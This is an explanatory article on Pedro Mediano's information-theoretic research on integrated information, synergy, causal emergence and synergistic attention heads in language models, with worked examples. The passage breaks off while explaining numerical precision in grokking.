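# Pedro Mediano on information-theoretic emergence, integrated information and measures of machine consciousness

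## Who Pedro Mediano is, and the ideas of synergy and integration

Pedro A. M. Mediano is a computational neuroscientist who studies brains, artificial neural networks and consciousness using information theory, the mathematics of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. He has been Associate Professor in Neural Computation at Imperial College London since September 2025 (Imperial College London, 2025). Much of his work concerns how to define and measure the ways a system can be more than the sum of its parts.

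Mediano studied physics at the University of Valencia from 2010 to 2014, spending the last year at Imperial College London. He then took a doctorate at Imperial under Murray Shanahan, in the Computational Neurodynamics group. His curriculum vitae lists two periods in industry during those five years: eighteen months as lead machine-learning scientist at Emotech, a London company building a personal robot called Olly, and a 2018 internship at DeepMind with Neil Rabinowitz and Matthew Botvinick. In October 2019 he moved to the University of Cambridge as a postdoctoral researcher in the psychology department's Consciousness and Cognition group. In his interview talk at Imperial in March 2022, *Synergy and information in complex neural systems*, he gave his goal as "discovering the principles of collective behaviour" in biological or artificial neurons. Imperial hired him as a lecturer, and his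 group is now the Machine Intelligence and Neural Dynamics (MIND) Lab. One of his doctoral students there, Alberto Liardi, is trying to turn measures of synergy into clinical markers of consciousness, according to Liardi's Imperial profile.

Mediano does little of this work alone. On his website he names Fernando Rosas and Andrea Luppi as his most frequent collaborators, and he has written about integrated information with Adam Barrett and Anil Seth, both at the University of Sussex, since at least 2018. Another page of the site, *Information theory in neuroscience*, lists the three questions that he says guide him: What are our tools actually measuring? Does that match what we want to measure? Can we improve them?

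He has asked those questions mainly about integrated information theory (IIT), a mathematical theory of consciousness. Mediano recalls that IIT "seemed perfect" to him early in his doctorate, but he came to think the usual story about it was "neither as simple nor as true" as some of its proponents suggest. In his 2019 thesis, *Integrated information theory in complex neural systems*, he defended IIT as a way to describe complex systems, leaving aside its claims about consciousness, but argued that its measures had serious faults. He also proposed a partial repair, integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which combines IIT with a method for sorting information into kinds.

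### What integrated information theory claims

IIT grew out of a proposal by Tononi and Edelman (1998), in *Consciousness and complexity*, that every conscious experience is both integrated, because a person has it as one whole, and differentiated, because it is one of a vast number of experiences the person could have had. The brain activity underneath should then show both properties at once. As Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory*, a review that Mediano co-wrote, this proposal was about explaining consciousness and left open what would suffice to produce it. Giulio Tononi took that further step alone in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), where he proposed that a system is conscious to the degree that it can integrate information. He compared a person with a digital camera whose chip holds a million light sensors.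 The chip can enter an immense number of states, but the camera would work just as well if the chip were cut into a million separate sensors, so the chip integrates nothing. To measure integrated information, which he called Φ (phi), Tononi divides a system in two, drives one half with random noise and counts the bits of effect that reach the other half, then does the same in the other direction. He looks for the division across which least gets through, allowing for the size of the halves. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the current version of the theory, make the stronger claim that an experience is identical to a cause–effect structure, roughly the whole pattern of ways in which the parts of a physical system constrain its past and future states. If they are right, measuring integration properly means measuring consciousness, so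 it matters a good deal what a given measure of integration counts.

### Mutual information and its parts

The unit of information is the bit. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, or entropy, because there are two equally likely outcomes; a fair die has about 2.6 bits. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. With H(X) for the entropy of X and H(X,Y) for the entropy of the pair,

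I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Two independent fair coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the second coin always lands the same way as the first, the joint entropy drops to 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it matches the first 89 per cent of the time, the mutual information is about half a bit. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is positive whenever two variables are statistically dependent, whether or not one causes the other.

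It is less helpful once there are several sources. Suppose two neurons respond to a stimulus. Mutual information gives the total that the pair carries about the stimulus, but the same total could arise because the neurons duplicate each other or because they complement each other. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, devised partial information decomposition (PID) to tell these apart. They split the information that sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y into four parts. Redundancy (Red) is what each source carries on its own. Unique information (Un₁ and Un₂) is what only one of them carries. Synergy (Syn) is available only when you take the two together. The parts have to add up as follows:

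I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, which we can calculate from the probabilities. But as Riedl and Rosas (2026) observe in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, there are three equations and four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to choose a formula for one of the parts, usually a redundancy function, and get the others by subtraction. They disagree about which formula to choose.

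In some cases the choice makes no difference, so long as no part may be negative. Toss two fair coins, write heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let the target be their parity: 0 if the coins match, 1 if they differ. (Engineers call this function exclusive-or.) Look at the first coin alone and the parity is still as likely to be 0 as 1, so that coin gives you 0 bits about it. The second coin alone gives 0 bits too. Look at both and you know the parity for certain, which is 1 bit. The first two equations now have 0 on the left, so redundancy and both kinds of unique information must be zero, and the third equation leaves

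1 = Syn.

All of the information is synergy.

If the target is a single fair coin and both sources are copies of it, each source alone gives 1 bit. The two together also give 1 bit, because the second copy adds nothing to the first. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives Un₂ + Syn = 0, so both terms are zero. Subtracting the second equation from the third shows that Un₁ is zero too, so the whole bit is redundancy.

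In both examples the sources jointly carry 1 bit, but they respond differently to losing a part. If you lose one of the copies, you still have all the information, whereas if you lose one of the two coins, you know nothing about their parity. Riedl and Rosas see a general trade-off between redundancy, which makes a system robust, and synergy, which lets it encode more with the same number of parts but makes it fragile.

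Most real systems will be mixtures, like one of Williams and Beer's own examples. The target has three equally likely outcomes, 0, 1 and 2. The first source reveals only whether the outcome is 2, and the second reveals only whether it is 1. Each source alone provides 0.918 bits about the target, and together they provide the 1.585 bits needed to identify it exactly. Williams and Beer's redundancy function takes the smaller of the amounts that the sources provide about each outcome and averages over the outcomes, which gives 0.585 bits of redundancy. Each source also has a third of a bit of unique information, about the outcome that it alone can confirm or exclude. The last third of a bit is synergy, since you need both sources to settle whether outcome 0 occurred. The choice of redundancy function matters in this example, because a different one could divide the same 1.585 bits differently.

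### The O-information

One useful quantity avoids the disagreement. If you subtract the first two PID equations from the third, the unique parts cancel:

Syn − Red = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y).

Every term on the right is mutual information, so the balance between synergy and redundancy is the same whichever redundancy function you choose. It is +1 bit for the parity example, −1 bit for the copies and about −0.25 bits for the three-outcome target. With the sign reversed, this is interaction information, an older quantity that earlier writers had called "odd" and "unfortunate" because it can be negative. Williams and Beer showed that it can be negative because it combines redundancy and synergy in one number. With more than three variables, it no longer reliably measures even the balance between them. If you keep adding coins to the parity example, interaction information alternates between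 −1 and +1.

In *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information* (2019), Rosas, Mediano, Michael Gastpar and Henrik Jensen developed a replacement that works for groups of any size. They called it the O-information (Ω), short for "information about organisational structure". It is the difference between two older measures of how strongly the variables in a group depend on one another. It treats all the variables alike, so nobody has to choose one as the target.

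Total correlation, C, is the sum of the entropies of the individual variables minus the entropy of the whole group. It is large when the variables strongly constrain one another. Dual total correlation, B, is the entropy of the whole group minus the sum of the uncertainties that would remain about each variable if you knew all the others. Subtracting this private uncertainty leaves the randomness that two or more variables share.

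C = [H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ)] − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)

B = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − [H(X₁ | all others) + … + H(Xₙ | all others)]

Ω = C − B

A positive Ω means that redundancy dominates, and a negative Ω means that synergy does. (This is the opposite sign from the balance Syn − Red.) The two standard examples, now as groups of three variables with no target, come out like this:

| Quantity, in bits | Two coins and their parity | Three copies of one coin |
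|---|---|---|
| Sum of single entropies | 3 | 3 |
| Entropy of the whole group | 2 | 1 |
| Private to single variables | 0 | 0 |
| Total correlation C | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Dual total correlation B | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| O-information Ω | −1 | +1 |

The parity group has an entropy of 2 bits because two coins are free and together determine the third value. The three copies have an entropy of 1 bit because only one coin is free. In both groups, any two variables determine the third, so no variable carries information that the other two lack. Rosas and colleagues proved that Ω for n binary variables ranges from 2 − n to n − 2, and that only an n-way parity reaches the minimum and only n copies of a fair coin reach the maximum.

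Ω is also easier to compute than a full PID. It requires only entropies, whereas the number of separate PID terms grows so fast that Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. But Ω gives less detail because it is a net figure. A parity triple (Ω = −1) and an unrelated triple of copies (Ω = 1) together have Ω = 0, as do six independent coins and three separate pairs of matching coins. A value near zero could therefore mean that there is no organisation beyond pairs, or that there is plenty of it but its contributions largely cancel. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at subgroups.

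In *An information-theoretic approach to self-organisation* (2018), Rosas, Mediano, Martin Ugarte and Jensen already distinguished redundancy from synergy. They treated the growth of structure in a system as the growth of statistical dependence among its parts, and tested the idea on cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that update by fixed rules.

The O-information paper also bears directly on IIT, because it uses the same two ingredients to examine one of the theory's precursors, a measure of complexity for brain-like networks that Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1994. They wanted the measure to be high when small groups of elements are nearly independent but the system as a whole is strongly interdependent. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* describes the intended behaviour as an inverted U, low when the elements are all independent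 or all synchronised and highest somewhere in between.

For three variables, though, this complexity equals (C + B)/3. The parity triple scores (1 + 2)/3 = 1 bit, and the three copies score (2 + 1)/3 = 1 bit. This is the maximum for three binary variables, so even variables that always match get the highest possible score. Rosas and colleagues found a similar tie in larger systems, where the maximum is higher. In simulations on randomly drawn distributions, the 1994 measure had a correlation above 0.97 with C + B. It seems to measure the amount of interdependence well but distinguish poorly between kinds.

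Riedl and Rosas make the same complaint about the word "integration". People use it for oneness, where every part carries the same information, and for cooperation, where the parts together carry information that none of them has alone. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires integration would presumably want to know which of the two a high score reflects. The O-information can often help tell them apart, but its definition doesn't refer to time, while IIT is about how a system's present state bears on its past and future.

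## Splitting a system's information and testing for emergence

PID allows only one target, which is awkward for a system of several parts that changes over time. If you treat the present states of two parts as sources and their joint future as the target, you learn where the information comes from, but not whether it ends up in one part, in both, or only in the two together. In *Beyond integrated information* (2019), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues proposed decomposing the sources and the target at the same time. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea more fully and tried it on data.

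### Sixteen ways to carry information forward

Two toy systems show how ΦID works. In system A, both parts hold the same random bit and keep it. In system B, the parts are two coins that land at random at every step, except that their parity (whether they match or differ) never changes.

Each system carries 1 bit of information from its present to its future. In A, the future has only 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the present removes it. In B, the future pair has four equally likely states, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the present parity rules out two of them, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.

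ΦID starts from this total, the mutual information between the joint present and the joint future. It sorts the information by how the parts hold it now (redundantly, uniquely in part 1, uniquely in part 2, or synergistically) and again by how they will hold it at the next step. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 terms. Red→Red is information that both parts have now and both will still have. Syn→Syn is information that sits in the joint pattern now and will sit in the joint pattern later. Mediano and colleagues group the terms into six kinds:

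| Held now ↓ / held next → | Red | Un₁ | Un₂ | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | storage | erasure | erasure | upward causation |
| Un₁ | copy | storage | transfer | upward causation |
| Un₂ | copy | transfer | storage | upward causation |
| Syn | downward causation | downward causation | downward causation | storage |

For the toy systems, ordinary mutual information determines all 16 values if no term is negative. In B, neither coin alone gives any information about the future pair, so the first three rows are zero. The present pair gives no information about either future coin alone, so the first three entries of the last row are also zero. That leaves only Syn→Syn, which must be 1 bit. In A, part 1 alone predicts its own future perfectly, which accounts for the whole bit, so the Un₂ and Syn rows and columns are zero. By the same argument for part 2, the Un₁ row and column are zero,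 so the whole bit is Red→Red.

Most systems are harder to decompose. There are nine mutual informations between the present and the future, because at each time you can take either part alone or both together. These give nine equations, and a PID redundancy function gives six more. There are 16 unknowns, so you need one more formula, for the information that both parts hold now and both will hold next.

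### Negative integration

One practical version of Φ, the "whole-minus-sum" measure, takes what the whole system predicts about its own future and subtracts what each part predicts about its own:

Φ = I(whole now; whole next) − Σ I(part now; same part next).

B scores 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. A scores 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. It's hard to say what −1 bits of integration could mean, and some researchers had rejected the measure for this reason.

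A's score is negative because both of its parts store the same bit, so the subtraction removes it twice. ΦID shows that, in general, this Φ equals the seven terms that involve synergy, plus the two transfer terms, minus Red→Red. Mediano and colleagues therefore defined a revised measure, Φᴿ, which adds Red→Red back. With Φᴿ, A scores 0 and B still scores 1.

The correction changes how the measure handles only one term, but it can reverse a conclusion about how integrated a system is. They ran a computer model of the whole brain, built on a map of human nerve-fibre connections, and gradually strengthened the coupling between regions. At one point the firing rate rose sharply, close to the setting at which the model best fits data from awake people. The uncorrected Φ fell to its lowest there, often below zero, while Φᴿ peaked.

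Φᴿ still adds together different kinds of terms. If one part's bit moves to the other part, the system scores 1, like B, but its score comes entirely from transfer (Un₁→Un₂). If the parity of both parts determines the next state of one of them, the system also scores 1, but entirely from downward causation (Syn→Un₁). Other measures of integration add up different sets of terms. Causal density, which totals the influence of each part on the other, is zero for B.

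The same mixing affects standard measures of influence. In recordings from 40 healthy people watching the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mediano and colleagues confirmed that breathing predicts later heartbeat better than heartbeat predicts later breathing. Most of this predictive information, which researchers usually call transfer, was Syn→Un, information held jointly by the two signals. The transfer term itself did not differ significantly between the two directions.

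### Causal emergence

Philosophers have long argued about whether a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack. If the parts completely fix a feature of the whole, it's unclear what the feature could add. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, answered with a definition. Let V be a feature that depends only on the system's present state, so that anyone who knows the complete state gains nothing by also knowing V. V is causally emergent if it has unique information about the system's future when you compare it with the parts one at a time:

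Un(V now; system next | parts now) > 0.

In B, let V be the parity. Someone who sees both coins knows the parity, so it adds nothing to the complete state. But neither coin alone predicts anything, so the parity's 1 bit is unique. In A, let V be the shared bit. Each part already has it, so V has no unique information. The definition avoids the paradox by comparing V with the parts separately, whereas the complete state includes how they combine. A stricter version, emergence of order k, compares V with every group of up to k parts.

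Rosas and colleagues proved that a system can have an emergent feature if and only if its parts hold synergistic information about its future. You can therefore test whether emergence is possible without guessing V. They then used ΦID to divide emergence into downward causation and causal decoupling. In downward causation, V predicts the future of particular parts, as when the parity of all the coins fixes the next state of the first coin. In causal decoupling, V predicts a future property of the whole. B is a pure case of causal decoupling, because the parity persists although no coin influences another. They compare such a feature to a "statistical ghost".

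Estimating synergy directly takes a great deal of data when there are many parts, so they also derived a score for a chosen V:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part now; V next).

For the parity in B, Ψ = 1 − (0 + 0) = +1. For the shared bit in A, Ψ = 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. A positive Ψ guarantees emergence under any PID that meets a few conditions, such as never giving negative synergy, and calculating Ψ requires only pairwise statistics. A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because it can occur in a system with no synergy, such as A, or in a system with a lot of synergy whose parts duplicate one another enough.

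Rosas and colleagues tried Ψ on three systems. The first was the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which small persistent shapes called particles form. They set pairs of particles to collide on a board of 225 cells and took V to be the types of particle present. Ψ was 0.58. V's information about its own future was 0.99, but its information about any single cell was at most 0.009, so the particles look nearly decoupled from the cells. In the second system, a simulated flock of ten birds, the centre of mass was emergent only when the birds had a moderate tendency to avoid one another. The third was a macaque reaching for objects with 64 electrodes on the surface of its brain. The wrist's real position isn't a function of the recorded signals, so they used the position that a trained decoder inferred from them. Ψ was 1.275 over 8 milliseconds and stayed positive up to about 0.2 seconds.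 They call this a proof of concept, which seems right because a decoder had learned to assemble the emergent feature from many channels.

A positive score describes how a system behaves, not what causes that behaviour. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and others, 2022) distinguishes high-order mechanisms, which are interactions that involve three or more parts at once, from high-order behaviours, which are statistical patterns that you can't find by looking at pairs. High-order behaviours can occur without high-order mechanisms. For example, if a quantity is just the sum of two independent Gaussian signals and some noise, all with equal variance, synergy exceeds redundancy by about 0.2 bits.

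### Larger systems

Ψ can miss more emergence as the number of parts grows. Suppose each of ten parts has a copy of the same persistent bit, as in A, plus one coin from a ten-coin version of B. If V is the shared bit together with the parity, V predicts 2 bits of its own future and each part predicts 1 of them. Ψ is then 2 − 10 = −8, although the parity is as emergent as before.

*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026, with Mediano as senior author) adds the over-subtracted redundancy back in stages. The first stage restores the information all n parts share, multiplied by n − 1. In the ten-part example, this adds 9 bits, bringing the score to +1. Later stages correct for information that smaller groups share, but require increasing amounts of computation.

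In the flocking model, the first correction raised the score of a rigid flock with no avoidance from −1.39 to 0.66, and of one with moderate avoidance from 0.63 to 0.78. When Sas and colleagues applied every stage, the rigid flock scored higher, so emergence no longer peaked at moderate avoidance as it had in 2020. They say the model needs to be explored in finer detail before they can draw a strict conclusion. They also analysed six groups of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in a tank. The first correction raised the average score from −0.01 to 0.98.

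Unlike the original Ψ, the corrected version needs a redundancy function. Sas and colleagues used the minimum-mutual-information rule, which sets redundancy to the smallest amount of information that any one source provides. Riedl and Rosas point out that this is an upper bound on redundancy. With ten parts, the first correction multiplies any overestimate by nine, so a positive corrected score is weaker evidence of emergence than a positive Ψ.

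### Hoel's alternative

Erik Hoel, at Tufts University, has a rival theory that is also called causal emergence. Hoel (2026) recounts in *Quantifying emergent complexity* that he and his co-authors introduced it in 2013. They calculate a system's effective information by setting it to each of its possible states equally often and measuring the mutual information between these interventions and their effects. Then they merge states into coarser descriptions and look for the description with the most effective information.

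B has four states, and each leads to either of two states with equal probability. Its effective information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Merging the states by parity leaves two states that each always lead to themselves, so the effective information is again 1 bit. The gain under the 2013 measure is therefore zero, while Ψ is 1 bit.

The result changes if you divide effective information by its maximum. The four-state description then scores 1/2 and the parity description scores 1/1. *Flickering Emergences* interprets Hoel's original criterion as this normalised ratio, which his newer theory, Causal Emergence 2.0, also uses. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) writes the ratio as determinism (how surely a cause fixes its effect) plus specificity (how distinct the effects of different causes are) minus 1. For B, this gives 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 for the coins and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for parity. Causal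 Emergence 2.0 also divides the gain among intermediate descriptions. Merging only the two states in which the coins match contributes about 0.08, and merging the other two as well contributes the remaining 0.42.

So the newer version and Ψ both classify B as emergent, but for different reasons. Hoel's measures depend on a system's states, regardless of how those states divide into parts. Suppose you take B's parity and its first coin as its two parts. Nothing physical has changed, and Hoel's numbers stay the same. But one part now stores its own bit, so Ψ = 1 − (1 + 0) = 0 and the synergy is gone. In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) accept this and argue that the result of a theory about parts and wholes should change when the parts do. That is a fair reply where the parts are obvious, as with birds. It helps less with scalp electrodes, each of which picks up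 a mixture of brain sources, and Rosas and colleagues list that case as an open problem.

The two camps also disagree about intervention. Rosas and colleagues object that setting a system to every state may count transitions it never makes on its own. In A, for example, the two parts never differ. But intervention can distinguish versions of A that look identical from outside. Forcing the parts to differ shows whether each keeps its own bit, in which case the system can carry 2 bits, or both copy part 1, in which case it can carry only 1. Mediano and colleagues reply in their review that their formulas work with either kind of data and only the interpretation changes. The fish and macaque data come from observation, so those results concern prediction.

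A later proposal from the same group is closer to Hoel's interest in levels. In *Software in the natural world* (2024), Rosas, Geiger, Mediano and others look for levels of a system that run like software, meaning you can predict them from their own past without knowing the hardware underneath. The parity in B passes this test, and so does the shared bit in A, which has no synergy.

### The choice of redundancy function

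The most serious criticism of ΦID is that most of its 16 values depend on a formula that nobody has shown to be right. If a target records two independent fair coins, each coin intuitively supplies 1 bit of its own, so there should be 2 bits of unique information. The minimum-mutual-information rule instead gives a redundancy of min(1, 1) = 1 bit, which leaves no unique information and, since the total is 2 bits, 1 bit of synergy. This happens because the rule compares only how much information each coin provides, not what that information is about.

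The problem carries over to ΦID. If two unconnected parts each keep an independent bit, the natural answer is 1 bit of Un₁→Un₁ and 1 bit of Un₂→Un₂. The ΦID version of the minimum rule gives those 2 bits, but it also gives 2 bits of Syn→Syn, along with two other terms of +1 bit and four of −1 bit that bring the total back to the correct 2 bits. Two unconnected Gaussian signals that predict their own futures equally well produce the same pattern, because the rule uses only the nine mutual informations. Φᴿ is still correctly zero in this example, so a sum of terms can be correct even when some of the terms are wrong.

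Defenders of the method answer that the choice of function often matters little in practice. Riedl and Rosas note that many of the proposed functions agree in practical scenarios, and they regard the minimum rule as the standard choice for Gaussian variables, though perhaps not for others. Mediano and colleagues repeated all of their 2021 numerical examples with two different functions and got the same results. This supports their findings in those examples but doesn't show which function to trust when the functions disagree.

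Raw information values can differ a lot even between similar systems, which makes it risky to compare datasets. In *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (2024), Liardi, Rosas, Mediano (as senior author) and colleagues address this by normalising a measured decomposition against null models, which they also use to test whether it is statistically significant. The method still requires choosing a redundancy function first.

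There may be no redundancy function with every property we want. Suppose we require that independent sources share no redundancy about a target that copies them, which would fix the two-coin example. Then suppose the coins' parity is a third source, and the target records all three. Any two of the sources are independent and together determine the target, so no pair can share any redundancy. Each source provides 1 bit, so if no term can be negative, the three sources must provide at least 3 bits in total, but the target contains only 2.

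*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) sharpened this older result and proved a more basic one. No PID can have terms that are all non-negative, be unaffected by how the outcomes are labelled, and satisfy a chain rule for targets. Under this chain rule, information about two targets equals information about the first plus information about the second given the first. Ordinary mutual information has all three properties. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) proves that non-negativity also conflicts with a chain rule for sources.

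After choosing a function, researchers still have to estimate the terms from limited data. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026) observe in *DIPHINE* that existing ΦID methods handle only discrete or Gaussian data, and they trained a neural network to estimate the terms for other continuous systems. They also proved that, under the minimum rule, Syn→Syn is the hardest of the 16 terms to estimate. This is the term that carries all of system B's information.

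## Synergy and delayed learning in artificial neural networks

Artificial networks are easier to study with these methods than brains, because researchers can record every unit, switch some of them off and retrain the rest. Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, followed small generative networks through training and found two phases. In the first, which was short, the neurons learned redundant information about the target. In the second, they began to specialise, and each learned unique information.

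In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2024), Proca, Rosas, Mediano (the last author) and colleagues studied when networks use synergy. Most of their networks had ten neurons per layer. In those that computed the parity of two inputs, removing the most synergistic neurons harmed performance more than removing the least synergistic ones. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, increased redundancy and made the networks more robust. In a simulated 3D world, synergy rose when an agent that had learned to combine two clues went on to train with three, even though it never fully mastered the new task. Synergy didn't rise when the agent only had to walk further for its reward. Networks that had to maintain performance on two decision tasks also had more synergy when the tasks used different input channels than when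 they shared one. Synergy therefore seems to be associated with combining sources rather than with learning more tasks of the same kind.

### A synergistic core in language models

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), again with Mediano as last author, studied the same question in large language models. Its method was copied from a brain-imaging study, *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2022), which mapped which regions of the human brain interact mainly through redundancy and which through synergy. Redundancy dominated in the regions for sensation and movement, and synergy in the higher-order networks that support complex cognition. Human brains also relied more on synergy than those of other primates.

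A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. These heads gather information from earlier tokens. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model sixty short prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to a dialogue about loss, and had it generate 100 tokens in reply. Each head produces a vector (a list of numbers) at each token. The researchers recorded only the vector's length (its L2 norm), so each head yielded a series of 100 values per prompt.

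They then applied ΦID to every pair of heads, treating each token as one time step. Of the 16 terms, they used Syn→Syn to measure synergy and Red→Red to measure redundancy. They averaged these over prompts and partners to give each head a synergy score and a redundancy score, ranked the heads on both, and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. In a model with 100 heads, a head that ranks 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy, counting up from the lowest, would get 90 − 20 = 70.

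The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families. DeepSeek V2 Lite is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised subnetworks, or experts, so they analysed the experts instead of the heads. In all the models, the middle layers were the most synergistic and the early and late layers the most redundant. This resembles the brain map, where redundancy dominates near the input and output. Strong synergistic links formed a network with short routes between any two heads, and strong redundant links formed separate clusters, as Luppi and colleagues had found in people.

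Any ranking puts some heads at the top, even in an untrained network, so the evidence is where those heads are. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues checked their positions in Pythia-1B, a research model with public snapshots from throughout its training. In the earliest snapshots, the ranks followed no visible pattern across the layers. The peak in the middle layers appeared gradually during training, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce it.

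They also tested whether the synergistic heads matter to what a model does. Switching heads off one after another, starting with the most synergistic, changed the model's next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. In a second test, they added random noise to a quarter of the heads and gave the models problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Accuracy fell most when the noise was added to the most synergistic quarter and least when it was added to the most redundant quarter.

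The last experiment retrained only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. This was either the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs for each. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to problems it attempts, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy. Its advantage in Hedges' g (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs) was about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant heads. Under supervised training, where the model imitates worked solutions, the three halves did equally well. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, which any part of the network can do, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation, which needs synergy. But the two kinds of training also used different datasets,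 which may explain some of the difference.

The g of 1.4 is imprecise because each condition had only five runs. Its rough 95 per cent interval is about 0 to 2.8. The comparison with redundant heads provides much stronger evidence, though a large g can result from very consistent runs as well as from a large gain in accuracy.

### Is it really synergy?

The choice of measurements limits what the ranking can show. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm discards most of what a head computes, since two vectors can have the same length and point in opposite directions. They also left out the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that alternate with attention and hold a large share of a model's parameters. Riedl and Rosas point out that the analysis detects only synergy between pairs. It would miss information carried by the parity of three heads but not available from any two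 of them.

It is also unclear which redundancy function the language-model paper used. Its methods section gives Williams and Beer's formula, but Riedl and Rosas report that the study used the minimum-mutual-information rule. The minimum rule seems more likely, because Rosas co-wrote both papers and the calculations ran on the code that Mediano and colleagues released with ΦID. Proca and colleagues note that the two functions give very similar results for Gaussian data, so the choice may not matter much.

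The bigger worry is that the minimum rule, as described earlier, finds Syn→Syn even between unconnected signals that each predict their own future. A head whose output norm drifts slowly and independently of every other head could therefore rank as highly synergistic. Switching heads off wouldn't expose the mistake, because losing a head that does a job no other head does would also hurt performance. Shifting the heads' time series relative to one another would test for this, since it preserves each head's own pattern and breaks the links between them, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such control.

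Depth is another possible explanation. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers and the random heads come from all layers, so the tests partly compare the middle layers with the whole model. Random heads from the same layers as the synergistic ones would make a better comparison. Until someone runs these controls, the safest reading is that training gives the middle layers a distinctive statistical signature and that heads with this signature matter more than most, but it is still unclear whether synergy is the reason.

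### Emergence during learning

Researchers have also applied this research programme's other main tool, the emergence score Ψ, to artificial networks. In *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026), with Mediano as last author, studied reservoir computers, in which a fixed random network feeds a trainable output. As an evolutionary search tuned the network's settings for better prediction, emergence and performance rose together.

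In July 2026 two other Imperial researchers, Rajpal and Goodman, working without Mediano, tracked Ψ during training. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), they added a narrow trainable layer to a reservoir of 500 units. The network had to predict the next step of a ten-dimensional signal generated from a three-dimensional system, such as the chaotic Lorenz attractor. It could also predict systems it had never seen, but only when it had the narrow layer. To calculate Ψ, they used the three main components of the narrow layer's activity as the whole-system feature V and the 500 units as the parts. While the prediction error fell steadily, Ψ first fell and then rose. They found a similar dip and rise in recordings from eight rats learning a maze.

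Rajpal and Goodman interpret the dip as memorisation and the rise as generalisation, and they connect the turning point with grokking. Their follow-up, *Invariance before structure* (2026), weakens this interpretation. They trained the same kind of network on scrambled targets, and Ψ still dipped but didn't recover. So the rise seems to depend on learning the task, but the dip doesn't. The error on unseen systems also fell steadily from the start, so generalisation wasn't delayed. Ψ stayed negative throughout, even after they corrected for redundancy between pairs of units. They interpret only its changes, which is reasonable, but a negative score doesn't establish emergence, even if it is rising.

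### Grokking and rounding errors

In grokking proper, a network can get every training example right and still fail on unseen ones for thousands of steps, then suddenly get nearly all of them right. A typical task is addition modulo 113, where you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking is a switch from redundancy to synergy. Early in training, a network can improve by picking up whatever individual inputs reveal. Synergistic information, like the parity of two coins, can't be learned piece by piece in this way, so the network gets it only after finding the right combination of weights. They cite a 2024 study by Clauw and colleagues as partial support. The second phase that Tax and colleagues saw in 2017 was a rise in unique information, so it isn't quite the same transition.

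Mediano has also worked on a very different explanation that doesn't use information decomposition, with Lucas Prieto, Melih Barsbey and Tolga Birdal, his joint senior author. Their paper, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), traces both the delay and the frequent failure to grok to how networks lower their training error once they have fitted the data.

A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer y:

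loss = −log [ exp(z_y) / Σₖ exp(z_k) ].

If there are two classes and the correct one leads by d, the loss is log(1 + exp(−d)). This is always positive mathematically, but computers store numbers to limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computed loss is exactly zero once the lead exceeds about 16.6. In 64-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 36.7.

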